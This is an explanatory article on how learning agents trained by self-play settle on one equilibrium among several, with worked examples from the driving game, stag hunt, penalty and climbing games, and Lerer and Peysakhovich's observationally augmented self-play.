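# How learning agents acquire social conventions and settle on one equilibrium among several

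## Why a game can have several stable outcomes, and what a convention is

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Many games have more than one stable outcome, and game theorists call the question of which one the players reach *equilibrium selection*. The question has become a practical one in machine learning because engineers often train artificial agents by having them play with copies of themselves. These agents tend to settle on one stable outcome, but the people and machines they later meet may have settled on a different one.

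Driving is the standard example. Two cars approach each other on a narrow, unmarked road, and each driver must keep to the left or to the right. If both keep left, or both keep right, they pass safely. Otherwise they collide. Score a safe pass as 1 and a collision as 0, with the row driver's payoff written first:

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
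| **Driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. There is nothing to observe here, so a policy is just a side of the road, or a probability of taking each side. A *best response* is a policy that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the other driver keeps left, the best response is to keep left. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Both drivers keeping left is a Nash equilibrium, since a driver who switches alone reduces their payoff from 1 to 0. Both keeping right is also one, for the same reason. The two equilibria have equal payoffs, so the payoffs don't determine which one the drivers settle on.

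In the third equilibrium, each driver tosses a fair coin. Against a coin-tosser, a driver earns ½ on average on either side, so neither can gain by changing. But this equilibrium is fragile, because if one driver favours the right even slightly, the other does best by always keeping right, and the pair moves towards one of the two equilibria in which both keep to the same side.

The driving game is a *common-payoff game*, in which all players receive the same reward. At the opposite extreme are *zero-sum games* such as chess, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Both are special cases of the *general-sum game*, in which the payoffs need not sum to a constant and the players' interests may partly agree and partly conflict. For example, when a phone call drops, each person would rather the other paid to call back, but would rather pay than not talk at all. This game also has two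 equilibria in which neither player randomises, one for each possible caller, but unlike in the driving game, the players disagree about which is better.

### Conventions and focal points

Societies solve the driving problem by settling on a side and sticking to it. The philosopher David Lewis based his 1969 account of social convention on cases like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that some regularities, such as eating and sleeping, are not conventions. On Lewis's definition, a regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention when five conditions hold: (1) everyone conforms to it; (2) everyone expects everyone else to conform; (3) people have roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions; (4) each person wants full conformity, provided that at least all but one already conform; and (5) there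 is some incompatible regularity that people would have wanted to follow on the same terms. All of this must also be *common knowledge*: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fifth condition captures the idea that conventions are arbitrary. No agreement or authority is needed, because each driver has a reason to keep right once the others do. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) says Lewis's account is arguably still the received view in philosophy.

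Some of these conditions are too demanding for learning agents, and perhaps for people. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* notes that Lewis restricted himself to problems in which "coincidence of interest predominates". The economist Robert Sugden objected that this leaves out property. Suppose the possessor of an object fights for it and everyone else backs down. This pattern can be stable, but each person would prefer the others to back down even from objects the others possess, so it fails Lewis's condition that everyone wants full conformity. Tyler Burge challenged the knowledge requirement with the example of an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that their language is still conventional because it arose by historical accident and they could have learned another with comparable effort. Software that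 has only interacted with copies of itself is in a similar position. Researchers on learning agents therefore use a less demanding definition. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) treats a convention as one of multiple possible equilibria in a coordination game. Extending this to games with some conflict of interest gives a workable definition: a convention is one of several possible equilibria that a group plays and expects its members to play.

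Lewis drew on the economist Thomas Schelling, who examined in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people coordinate without an existing convention or a chance to talk. Schelling asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City. Any place and time would do if both chose it, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. He called such an answer a *focal point*, an option that people choose because it stands out and they expect others to choose it. Schelling also asked 40 people to each claim a share of $100, knowing they would get nothing if their claim and a partner's added up to more than $100, and 36 claimed $50. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden later showed that people search for focal points deliberately. When asked to name any year, many participants gave the year of their birth, but when paid to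 match an anonymous partner, most gave the current year. Focal points depend on what the options mean to the people choosing, so an agent that knows two actions only as "0" and "1" has no such meanings to draw on.

### Learning by self-play

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns without being shown what to do. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. After many repetitions, often millions in a simulator, the policy may be very good. When there are several agents, the learner also needs partners or opponents. In *self-play*, it trains with copies of itself or with other agents that learn alongside it. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, credit self-play with superhuman performance in poker, Go and chess, and note that it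 is very convenient because a simulator can generate unlimited training data.

In the driving game, suppose an agent keeps right with probability *p* and its partner does so with probability *q*. They pass safely with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). This probability changes with *p* at the rate 2*q* − 1, which is positive when the partner keeps right more than half the time and negative when it does so less than half. Two copies of an agent learning through self-play will therefore move to 100 per cent if they both start at 51, and to zero if they both start at 49. The starting points that lead to "right" form that equilibrium's *basin of attraction*. A run that starts near 50 per cent can reach either equilibrium, depending on chance in its first few trials.

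In a two-player zero-sum game, it does not matter which equilibrium a run finds. Take two equilibria, A = (a₁, a₂) and B = (b₁, b₂), and write *u* for player 1's payoff, which player 2 wants to minimize. Since a₁ is a best response to a₂, *u*(a₁, a₂) ≥ *u*(b₁, a₂). Since b₂ is a best response to b₁, *u*(b₁, a₂) ≥ *u*(b₁, b₂). So A gives player 1 at least as high a payoff as B. The same steps with A and B exchanged show that B gives at least as high a payoff as A, so all three payoffs above are equal. The pair (b₁, a₂) is therefore an equilibrium too, because b₁ gets the highest payoff possible against a₂, and a₂ holds b₁ to its lowest possible payoff. *Student of Games* (2021) calls such equilibria interchangeable. Playing a₁ also guarantees player 1 at least the equilibrium payoff against any opponent, because a₂ already minimizes the payoff of a₁.

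The equilibrium policy has these protections, but self-play still has to find it. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ, the only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. Simple learners tend to cycle around this equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that the average of their play converges even where the latest policy does not, so an engineer who deploys the latest policy may deploy the wrong one. This problem has standard remedies and is separate from the problem of choosing among equilibria.

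Outside two-player zero-sum games, the argument fails at its second step. In the driving game, the other driver is trying to raise the shared payoff, so that driver's equilibrium policy need not be the worst case. If one driver plays "left" from one equilibrium and the other plays "right" from the other equilibrium, the cars crash. MacQueen and Wright measure this possible loss as *vulnerability*, the difference between what a policy earns with its training partners and the least it could earn with new ones. In the driving game the vulnerability is 1, the entire payoff.

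Even zero-sum games can be difficult once there are three players. In an example from MacQueen and Wright, two players attack each other while a third relaxes. No player can gain by changing strategy alone, because an attacker who turned on the third player would lose its winnings to the other attacker. But if both attackers turn on the third player at once, it suffers two undefended attacks. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) reports a related failure in a symmetric zero-sum game for more than two players, where self-play can end at different equilibria if it starts near the boundary between their basins. Self-play can still do well in such games, and it has beaten professionals at multiplayer poker without a comparable guarantee.

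Researchers detect mismatched conventions with *cross-play*, a test that pairs agents from separate training runs or sources. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual calculation, which uses several training runs of one algorithm that differ only in their random numbers. The self-play score is the average reward when each agent plays with its own training partner. The cross-play score is the average over all pairings of agents from different runs, with each run supplying each role in turn. A large gap indicates that the agents rely on arbitrary habits formed in training.

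Suppose each run of the driving game ends at "left" or "right" with equal probability. Every run scores a perfect 1 in self-play. Two agents from different runs are both on the left with probability ¼ and both on the right with probability ¼, so they pass safely half the time and the expected cross-play score is ½. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes the same result for robots that learn to swerve around each other. If runs reach one side with probability *r*, the matching rate is *r*² + (1 − *r*)², which is only 0.82 when *r* is 0.9. A realistic task contains more than one such choice. With ten independent choices, each equally likely to end at left or right, two runs would agree on all ten less than once in a thousand pairings.

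No agent has made a mistake here, and the training curves look normal. Wolski and colleagues still describe arbitrary conventions as the typical product of off-the-shelf algorithms, so the problem is not limited to early methods. Agents can also get a high cross-play score and still be unsafe. If every run happened to settle on "right", the agents would coordinate perfectly with one another but crash in Britain, where people drive on the left. Lerer and Peysakhovich give essentially this warning about self-driving cars, which may avoid each other in simulation but then drive on the wrong side of the road for the society they enter.

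### Repetition adds equilibria

So far the players have met only once. In a *repeated game* they play the same game many times, and a policy can depend on what happened before. Repetition adds equilibria even to the driving game. "Left on odd days, right on even days" is stable if both drivers follow it, and for ten meetings there are 1,024 such schedules of lefts and rights.

The effect is more striking in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players either cooperates or defects. Garrido-Merchán uses these payoffs:

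| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

When the game is played once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because defecting earns a higher reward whatever the other player does. If the players meet indefinitely, cooperation can also be an equilibrium, provided they are patient enough. The *discount factor* γ measures their patience, with each round's reward valued at a fraction γ of the same reward one round earlier. Suppose both players use a policy called *grim trigger*, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting at once brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is therefore at least as good whenever γ ≥ ½. A milder policy, *tit-for-tat*, copies the other player's last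 move. Because it resumes cooperating as soon as the other player does, it deters defection less and sustains cooperation only when γ ≥ ⅔. Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium for every γ.

The *folk theorems* generalise this. In the version that Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986, each player has a floor, the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. For any average payoffs that the players could produce by mixing the game's outcomes and that give every player more than their floor, the repeated game has an equilibrium with those payoffs if the players are patient enough. This holds under mild technical conditions, including that everyone sees everyone's past actions. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the floor is 1, so (3, 3) qualifies, but so does the lopsided (4.3, 1.01).

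We therefore learn very little from a report that two learning agents "reached an equilibrium" of a repeated game. The design of the agents also matters. A policy with no memory of earlier rounds cannot punish a defection, so it cannot sustain cooperation by threat, whatever learning rule produced it. An experiment that finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 may simply have found the grim-trigger threshold.

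When a game has many equilibria, which one learning reaches, whether it is a good one, and whether it matches the one the agent's eventual partners play are separate questions. The equilibrium that learning reaches depends on the learning rule, the starting point and chance. Some equilibria are equally good, such as driving on the left and driving on the right, but others are not. Permanent defection is as stable as cooperation and gives each player a third of the payoff. An agent can also reach an excellent convention and still fail because its partners follow another. For example, a driver who arrives in a country with a poor rule of the road usually does better to follow it than to be the only one following a better rule.

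## The stag hunt: how a learning rule favours one outcome

The two conventions in the driving game are equally good. In the *stag hunt*, one equilibrium is better for everyone, and learning agents often end at the other one anyway. Two players each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and a safe option such as gathering food alone. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use these payoffs:

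| | Partner hunts | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player hunts** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player plays safe** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players hunting is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 4 to 3. Both playing safe is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 2 to 0. If the partner hunts with probability *p*, hunting earns 4*p* on average and playing safe earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so hunting is better only when *p* is above ⅔.

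This threshold determines the basins of attraction. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes a simple learning model in which each player starts with a belief about how likely the partner is to hunt, plays a best response to it, and then revises the belief towards what the partner did. If both beliefs start above ⅔, both players hunt, each sees the other hunt, and they keep hunting. If both start below ⅔, they play safe forever. If the starting beliefs are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the pair is certain to end up hunting in one case in nine and certain to end up playing safe in four.

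In the other four cases in nine, one player starts above the threshold and the other below, and the result depends on how quickly they revise their beliefs. Suppose each player starts with ten remembered rounds. Ann remembers Bob hunting in nine of them, and Bob remembers Ann hunting in five, so Ann hunts and Bob plays safe. After four more rounds, each has seen the other hunt in nine of fourteen rounds, which is below ⅔, and Ann switches to playing safe. If Bob had started with six remembered hunts, each would have seen nine hunts in thirteen rounds after three more rounds, which is above ⅔, and Bob would have joined the hunt.

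### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named the two properties that conflict here in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). An equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if it gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium does, so joint hunting is payoff-dominant. In a game with two players and two actions, the *risk-dominant* equilibrium is the safer one when players are unsure what the other will do. It is found by multiplying the losses each player would suffer by being the only one to switch away from an equilibrium. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for joint hunting and 2 × 2 = 4 for joint safety. Playing safe is risk-dominant because its product is larger. In a symmetric game such as this one, a quicker test is to find the best response to a partner who chooses by tossing a coin. Against such a partner, hunting earns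 2 on average and playing safe earns 2.5.

Harsanyi and Selten thought that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium over the risk-dominant one when the two differ. Harsanyi abandoned this view in 1995 in favour of risk dominance.

The payoff for hunting alone has a large effect on the basins, even though neither player receives it at either equilibrium. If it were 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to ½. If it were −10, the threshold would rise to 12/13, and each player would need to be more than 92 per cent sure that the other would hunt before hunting made sense. The equilibria are worth 4 and 2 in every version, so the size of the basins can't be worked out from those payoffs alone.

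### Rare mistakes and the long run

In the belief model, a pair that has settled on an equilibrium stays there. Two papers examine what happens when players keep making occasional mistakes. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) models players who respond to an incomplete sample of past play. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a finite population in which more successful strategies spread. In both models, mistakes occasionally move the whole group from one equilibrium to another, and some equilibria are much easier to leave than others.

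A simplified version with ten players shows why. In each round, every player chooses the best response to the previous round's choices, but with a small probability ε plays the other action by mistake. Hunting is the best response if more than 6⅔ players hunted in the previous round, which means at least seven of the ten.

1. Suppose everyone plays safe. The group switches to hunting only if at least seven players make a mistake in the same round. When ε is small, the probability of this is roughly 120ε⁷.
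2. Suppose everyone hunts. Four mistakes leave six hunters, which is too few, so the group switches to playing safe. The probability of at least four mistakes is roughly 210ε⁴.
3. In the long run, the ratio of time spent hunting to time spent safe is the first probability divided by the second, or about 0.57ε³. This shrinks to zero as mistakes become rarer.

With ε at 10 per cent, a spell of hunting lasts about 78 rounds on average and a spell of safety about 110,000. Young calls an equilibrium *stochastically stable* if the group spends almost all its time there when mistakes are very rare. In symmetric games with two players, two actions and two equilibria like hunting and safety, the stochastically stable equilibrium is the risk-dominant one, because it has the larger basin and so takes more mistakes to leave.

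The result does not depend on every mistake being equally likely. Garrido-Merchán calculates the long-run behaviour of two players who revise one at a time and are less likely to make a mistake the more payoff it would lose them. The payoffs differ slightly from those above, but a player still loses 1 by being the only one to leave joint hunting and 2 by being the only one to leave joint safety, so the following percentages apply to both games. With very noisy choices, the pair spends 26 per cent of its time in joint hunting and 43 per cent in joint safety. With less noise, the figures are 12 and 85 per cent, and with very little noise, both players play safe 99.995 per cent of the time.

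But with ε at 1 per cent, the ten players would take about 500,000 rounds to abandon hunting, so a group that started out hunting could easily continue for a whole experiment. The long-run outcome also depends on the learning rule. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1996 that players who imitate successful others, instead of working out a best response, can end up at the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

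### Why exploration hides the better equilibrium

The same threshold applies to a reinforcement learner, which need not hold any belief about its partner. If the partner hunts with probability *q*, an agent's expected reward changes with its own probability of hunting at the rate 4*q* − (2 + *q*) = 3*q* − 2. This rate is negative when *q* is below ⅔, whereas the equivalent rate in the driving game changed sign at ½. An untrained neural network chooses almost evenly among its actions, and engineers often add a bonus for randomness to keep it exploring. Both agents therefore start near ½, inside the basin of the safe equilibrium. Each learns to hunt a little less, which makes hunting even less rewarding for the other.

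Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, found the same problem even in common-payoff games. Their agents used *Q-learning*, in which an agent keeps an estimate of the reward from each action and moves it part of the way towards each new reward it receives. In their *penalty game*, both players receive the number shown, and *k* is zero or negative:

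| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 10 | 0 | *k* |
| **b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **c** | *k* | 0 | 10 |

Early in training, the partner chooses actions more or less at random, so action a earns (10 + 0 + *k*)/3 on average and action b earns ⅔. This makes a look worse than b whenever *k* is below −8, even though a is part of an excellent equilibrium. With *k* at −100, a averages −30.

Their *climbing game* is harder still:

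| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, calculate that against a random partner the row player averages −6.33 from a, −5.67 from b and 1.67 from c. Both agents therefore begin with c and receive 5. The row player can then get 6 by switching to b, after which the column player can get 7 by doing the same. They stop there, short of the 11 they would receive if both played a, because a player who tries a alone receives −30.

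Seeing a partner's choices helps an agent less than one might expect. Claus and Boutilier compared agents that track only their own actions with *joint-action learners*, which also see the partner's actions and learn the value of every combination. A joint-action learner can correctly estimate the best outcome's value at 11 and still avoid it, because it judges each of its own actions by an average over the partner's actions, weighted by how often the partner has chosen each one. That average is close to the value the simpler agent learns.

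Claus and Boutilier also proved that, under standard conditions, both kinds of agent reach some equilibrium if exploration fades away. Which one they reach can depend on how it fades. Matignon and colleagues ran ordinary Q-learning on the penalty game with *k* at −100, using a "temperature" whose higher values make choices more random. They started it at 5,000 and multiplied it by a fixed factor after each of 3,000 rounds. The factor affected the outcome in ways an engineer could not have predicted from the payoffs. With a factor of 0.9, no trial ended at either of the best equilibria. With 0.997, 96.6 per cent did, plausibly because slow cooling gave the agents time to drift towards the same action, a or c, while both were still exploring. With 0.998 the figure fell to 73 per cent, probably because the choices were still quite random when the trial ended.

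### Ways to reach the better equilibrium

Some remedies change how an agent learns from bad results, which *optimistic* learners ignore. In distributed Q-learning, which Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed in 2000, an agent raises its estimates but never lowers them. In the climbing game, the row player's estimates for a, b and c therefore approach 11, 7 and 5, and it picks a. An agent also keeps its current choice until it finds a strictly better one. This settles ties in the penalty game, because both players keep the actions that first earn them 10. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that the method finds the best joint policy in common-payoff games without randomness.

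Randomness breaks it. In one variant of the climbing game, joint b pays either 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an optimist remembers the 14 and prefers it to 11. *Hysteretic* learners are a compromise that lowers estimates too, but at a slower rate than it raises them. *Lenient* learners ignore most low rewards at first and take more of them into account as they gain experience with an action. Matignon and colleagues did not test lenient learning because they found it too hard to tune. They did test a relative of it, recursive FMQ, which moves an estimate between the average and the best reward according to how often the best one has turned up. These are the percentages of 500 trials that ended at a best outcome, after tuning:

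| Method | Penalty game, *k* = −100 | Climbing game | Climbing, one random payoff | Climbing, all payoffs random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 97 | 16 | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed (optimistic) | 100 | 100 | 7 | not tested |
| Hysteretic | 100 | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 58 |

Recursive FMQ works only in games with a single state. In a larger test, two simulated predators had to trap a prey on a grid where moves often went astray. Hysteretic learners made about 40 captures per trial, while optimistic learners made about 25 and incurred nearly twice as many penalties for collisions and failed support. All these methods are for common-payoff games, where a learner can reasonably blame a low reward on its partner's exploration. A partner with different interests may be causing the low reward on purpose.

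Peysakhovich and Lerer change the reward instead. Their *prosocial* agent maximises (1 − α) times its own payoff plus α times its partner's. In the stag hunt above with α at ½, hunting alone is worth 1.5 instead of 0, because half of the partner's 3 now counts, and playing safe against a hunter falls from 3 to 1.5. The threshold drops from ⅔ to ⅙. Once α is above ⅔, hunting is better whatever the partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in any two-player, two-action stag hunt, giving just one player a high enough α makes joint hunting the only outcome on which learning settles. So an engineer who controls one agent may raise that agent's own long-run payoff by adding its partner's payoff to its reward.

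In their experiments with two players, one prosocial agent did almost as well as two. With five players on a star-shaped network, making the central player prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted, but in a fully connected group one prosocial agent had little influence. They also tested a *weak-link game*, where each player chooses an effort level and receives a multiple of the lowest effort in the group minus a penalty for their own effort. Coordination stayed poor in this game even when all five players were prosocial. In a grid-world hunt where the stag chased the nearest player, one prosocial agent helped little, because the stag repeatedly gored it before its partner arrived. The same two researchers later used a grid-world hunt to test whether a few observations of existing play could steer learning.

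This remedy also changes the problem the agent is solving, and Garrido-Merchán argues that engineers should say so rather than present it as a faster way to solve the original game. The remedy can leave the agent worse off in other games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where a partner can exploit a prosocial agent.

*Pareto Actor-Critic*, the algorithm of Christianos and colleagues, changes what the agent assumes about its partners and leaves the rewards as they are. It applies to *no-conflict games*, in which all players have the same set of most-preferred outcomes. These include common-payoff games and also the stag hunt, in which players' payoffs can differ but everyone likes joint hunting best. One network, the critic, estimates the value of each combination of actions. Another, the actor, chooses the agent's own action, and training scores that choice as if the partners would respond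 with whatever is best for the agent. Hunting therefore scores 4 and playing safe scores 3, however often the partner has hunted.

Christianos and colleagues tested the method on all 21 structurally distinct two-player, two-action no-conflict games with strictly ranked payoffs. It reached the best equilibrium in every game in all five runs, but 15 of these games have only one equilibrium. The most informative results come from three games resembling the stag hunt, which two standard learners did not solve consistently. The method was also the only one to reach a best equilibrium in the penalty game and in both the two- and three-player climbing games. In a foraging task where two agents must grab food together and a failed attempt carries a penalty of 0.6, it came close to the maximum score of 1, while none of the seven established algorithms scored significantly above zero. Its main drawback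 is the computation it requires, because the number of action combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. A version that reduces this computation by scoring agents in pairs settled on an inferior equilibrium in the three-player climbing game.

When players' interests conflict, there may be no outcome that everyone likes best. Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-Actor-Critic*, aim for a *correlated equilibrium* instead. The definition involves a device that draws a combination of actions from a known probability distribution and privately tells each player their part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from any instruction while the others follow theirs. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition. Tossing a coin to decide who calls back after a dropped phone call also meets it, though two people randomising separately could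 not reproduce the result.

Learners can approach correlated equilibria by reducing *swap regret*, which measures how much an agent would have gained by playing a different action every time it had played a particular one. If every agent's average swap regret goes to zero, the record of their joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. This does not solve the selection problem, because two agents that always play safe in the stag hunt have no swap regret. Lee and colleagues therefore maximise the sum of the agents' expected returns while penalising any agent's estimated regret above a set tolerance. They aim for a *Pareto-optimal* outcome, where no player could be made better off without making another worse off. Other researchers choose among equilibria by the worst-off player's payoff instead of the sum.

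Agents trained with Phi-Actor-Critic reached joint hunting in a repeated stag hunt, while the comparison methods tended towards the safe choice. In a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, the older method COMA had a tenth of Phi-Actor-Critic's regret but scored −91 against −42, so low regret alone was a poor guide to quality. In Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly if agents pick too many, Phi-Actor-Critic's agents collected a total of 134 points, against 117 for the next best method, but shared them less equally. The method covers general-sum games, but so far only those with discrete actions, and its regret figures are a neural network's estimates. Its agents also learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation is not a correlated equilibrium of a single round because a player told to cooperate gains by defecting. Repetition might support cooperation,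 but maximising the sum of payoffs would push agents towards it whether or not it was stable.

### Partners who learned differently

In all of these experiments, the agents learned alongside each other. An agent that has learned to hunt and then joins a group that plays safe receives 0 per round, instead of the 2 it would have earned by playing safe. Pareto Actor-Critic is particularly vulnerable to this loss because its training discards the evidence that a partner plays safe. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge a similar limit to their method, since a selfish agent does better than a prosocial one if the partner will not adapt enough to learn to hunt.

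Ranking equilibria by payoff also cannot break a tie between agents from separate runs. They can mismatch as in the driving game, but they lose more. If runs of the penalty game with *k* at −100 end at a and c equally often, the expected cross-play score is −45, while everyone could have had 2 from b. Lauer and Riedmiller's rule for settling ties does not help, since it relies on both agents having been present at the same first success. To match a partner from another run, an agent needs some information about what that partner does.

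## Traffic and signalling games: adding a few observations to self-play

Suppose an engineer has a good simulator of a town's roads and a short list of observations from the town, each recording a situation and what a driver did in it. The list is far too short for an agent to learn to drive from it alone. *Behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy by supervised learning to predict recorded actions, would produce an agent that behaves sensibly in the listed situations and guesses in the others. Self-play in the simulator would produce a competent driver that might keep to the wrong side of the road. Lerer and Peysakhovich combine the two in *observationally augmented self-play*, in which the agent learns to drive through self-play and needs the observations only to learn which convention the town follows.

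### Choosing the equilibrium that fits the data

The agent cannot practise with the group before joining it, so its policy has to be a best response to the group's from the start. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the group already plays an equilibrium, so the agent can learn a lot from a few observations. In the driving game, a policy can be any probability of keeping right, but only 0, ½ and 1 are equilibria. The probability of seeing a driver keep right is 1 if everyone keeps right, ½ if everyone tosses a coin and 0 if everyone keeps left.

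Ideally, the agent would consider every equilibrium of the game and choose the one that makes the observations most likely. If πᵢ(*a* | *s*) is the probability that agent *i* takes action *a* in situation *s*, it would maximise the sum of log πᵢ(*a* | *s*) over the observations, on the condition that every agent's policy is a best response to the others'. This is intractable in a realistic game, because finding even one best response is a full reinforcement learning problem and the number of equilibria can double with every extra situation where the agents can coordinate in two ways.

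Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore leave the search to self-play and use the data to steer it. The simulation contains a learner for every member of the group, and each learner *i* adjusts its policy to increase

expected reward + λ × (sum of log πᵢ(*a* | *s*) over the observations of member *i*).

The first term is the usual objective of *policy-gradient* learning, which adjusts a policy in the direction that increases its estimated reward. The second is behavioural cloning, weighted by λ.

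The driving game shows the effect of the second term. When two copies of an agent keep right with probability *p*, self-play alone raises *p* if 2*p* − 1 is positive. One observation of a driver keeping right adds λ/*p*, the slope of λ log *p*, to 2*p* − 1. With λ at 0.05, the sum is positive when *p* is above about 44 per cent, rather than 50, so the basin of "right" is larger. With λ above ⅛, the sum is positive at every *p*, and all runs end at "right".

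With the smaller weight, runs that start below 44 per cent also no longer end at zero. They settle at about 5.6 per cent, where the pull of the data cancels the pull of the reward, and this is not an equilibrium of the driving game. Lerer and Peysakhovich give an example with five agents, who each choose A or B and receive a point for every other agent who chose the same. The only equilibria in which no agent randomises are all A and all B. But if the data force one agent to choose A, the other four can settle on B. Each of the four earns 3 points and would earn only 1 by switching, while the fifth earns none and cannot switch.

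A constant λ can therefore create new equilibria, and training may stop at one of them. *Annealing* λ, or lowering it gradually to zero, remedies this because training then finishes on the game's real rewards. A run that has already entered the right basin will stay there. Lerer and Peysakhovich kept λ at 1 throughout their experiments and still obtained policies that fitted their partners' conventions, so any extra equilibria probably had small basins.

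### Why observations enlarge the basin

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a result about a simpler learning rule, in which two players take turns switching to a best response to the other's current policy. The players start with random policies, except that they take the observed action in every situation the data cover. Under this rule, the data affect only the starting point, so they cannot add equilibria.

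The theorem assumes *Markov strategic complements*. One policy is closer to a convention than another if the two differ only in situations where the first follows the convention. The condition holds if, whenever one player's policy moves closer to a convention, the other player's best response also moves closer or stays the same. In such a game, every starting point that would have led to the observed convention still does so after the data have altered it. For at least one observation, some starting point that would have led elsewhere now leads to the observed convention too.

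The first step of the proof supposes that the data move the first player closer to the convention. The condition then makes the second player's reply at least as close as it would have been without the data, and the same holds for each later reply until both players reach the convention. The second step starts with a policy that leads elsewhere and changes it to match the convention one situation at a time. The policy eventually becomes the convention, so one of these changes must move it into the basin, and an observation of that situation therefore helps.

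The condition excludes games in which following part of a convention is worse than following none of it. Suppose a road has two junctions, and changing sides between them is so dangerous that drivers who expect to do it take a detour. If a partner keeps left at both junctions, the best response is to take the road and keep left. If an observation then moves the partner to the right at the first junction only, the best response becomes the detour, which belongs to neither convention. The theorem also assumes that there are two players, that neither randomises in equilibrium and that taking turns always leads to an equilibrium, and it does not establish how much the basin grows.

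It also does not cover neural networks. Changing a network's action in one situation changes its behaviour in others, and an untrained network has not yet learned which situations are similar. Observationally augmented self-play therefore uses the data throughout training, not just at the start.

### Three experiments

In the first experiment, ten agents drove around a grid, each seeing only its own goal and the agents nearby. An agent earned 1 point and received a new goal when it reached its goal, and lost 0.1 points for hitting a wall and 5 for hitting another agent. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to phase in the collision penalty over the first 400,000 of 800,000 episodes, because otherwise the agents learned never to move. Across 20 runs of ordinary self-play, two incompatible conventions emerged, driving on the left and driving on the right. They then placed a single new agent among nine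 that already shared a convention. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten drivers, were enough for observationally augmented self-play to learn which side to drive on, and its reward approached that of agents who had trained together. Behavioural cloning on the same 20 observations did not produce a competent driver. Real traffic needs more data, though perhaps not much more. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 minutes of human driving.

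The second experiment was a signalling game with far more possible conventions. A speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and can send one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to move there. Both do better the closer the listener is to the goal. If each landmark gets its own symbol, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible languages. Agents from separate runs almost never share a language, and they did poorly when paired.

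Cloning was enough to train a new speaker but failed badly for a new listener. The speaker only has to learn one symbol for each of three landmarks. If every observation shows a randomly chosen landmark, it takes five or six observations on average to see all three. The listener also has to learn how to reach a landmark from anywhere on the map, and cloning did not teach this even with several hundred observations. Observationally augmented self-play needed relatively few observations because it learned to move by practising in the simulator. The equilibrium assumption helps less with learning the symbols. A speaker that has learned the symbols for two landmarks still has 18 candidates for the third, and self-play gives it no reason to prefer the right one.

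In the third experiment, two agents moved around an 8 × 8 grid with two plants and a stag. Stepping on a plant earned 1 point. If both agents stepped on the stag at the same moment, each earned 5 points, but an agent that stepped on it alone earned nothing. Agents trained by ordinary self-play did not learn to hunt together in any run. To get partners that hunted, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 40 pairs with modified rewards, in which plants were worth nothing and stepping on the stag alone earned 0.1 points. They then trained new agents on the original rewards, adding observations of these hunters. With a moderate number of observations, the new agents often learned to hunt, and they earned more than ordinary self-play agents did with their training partners.

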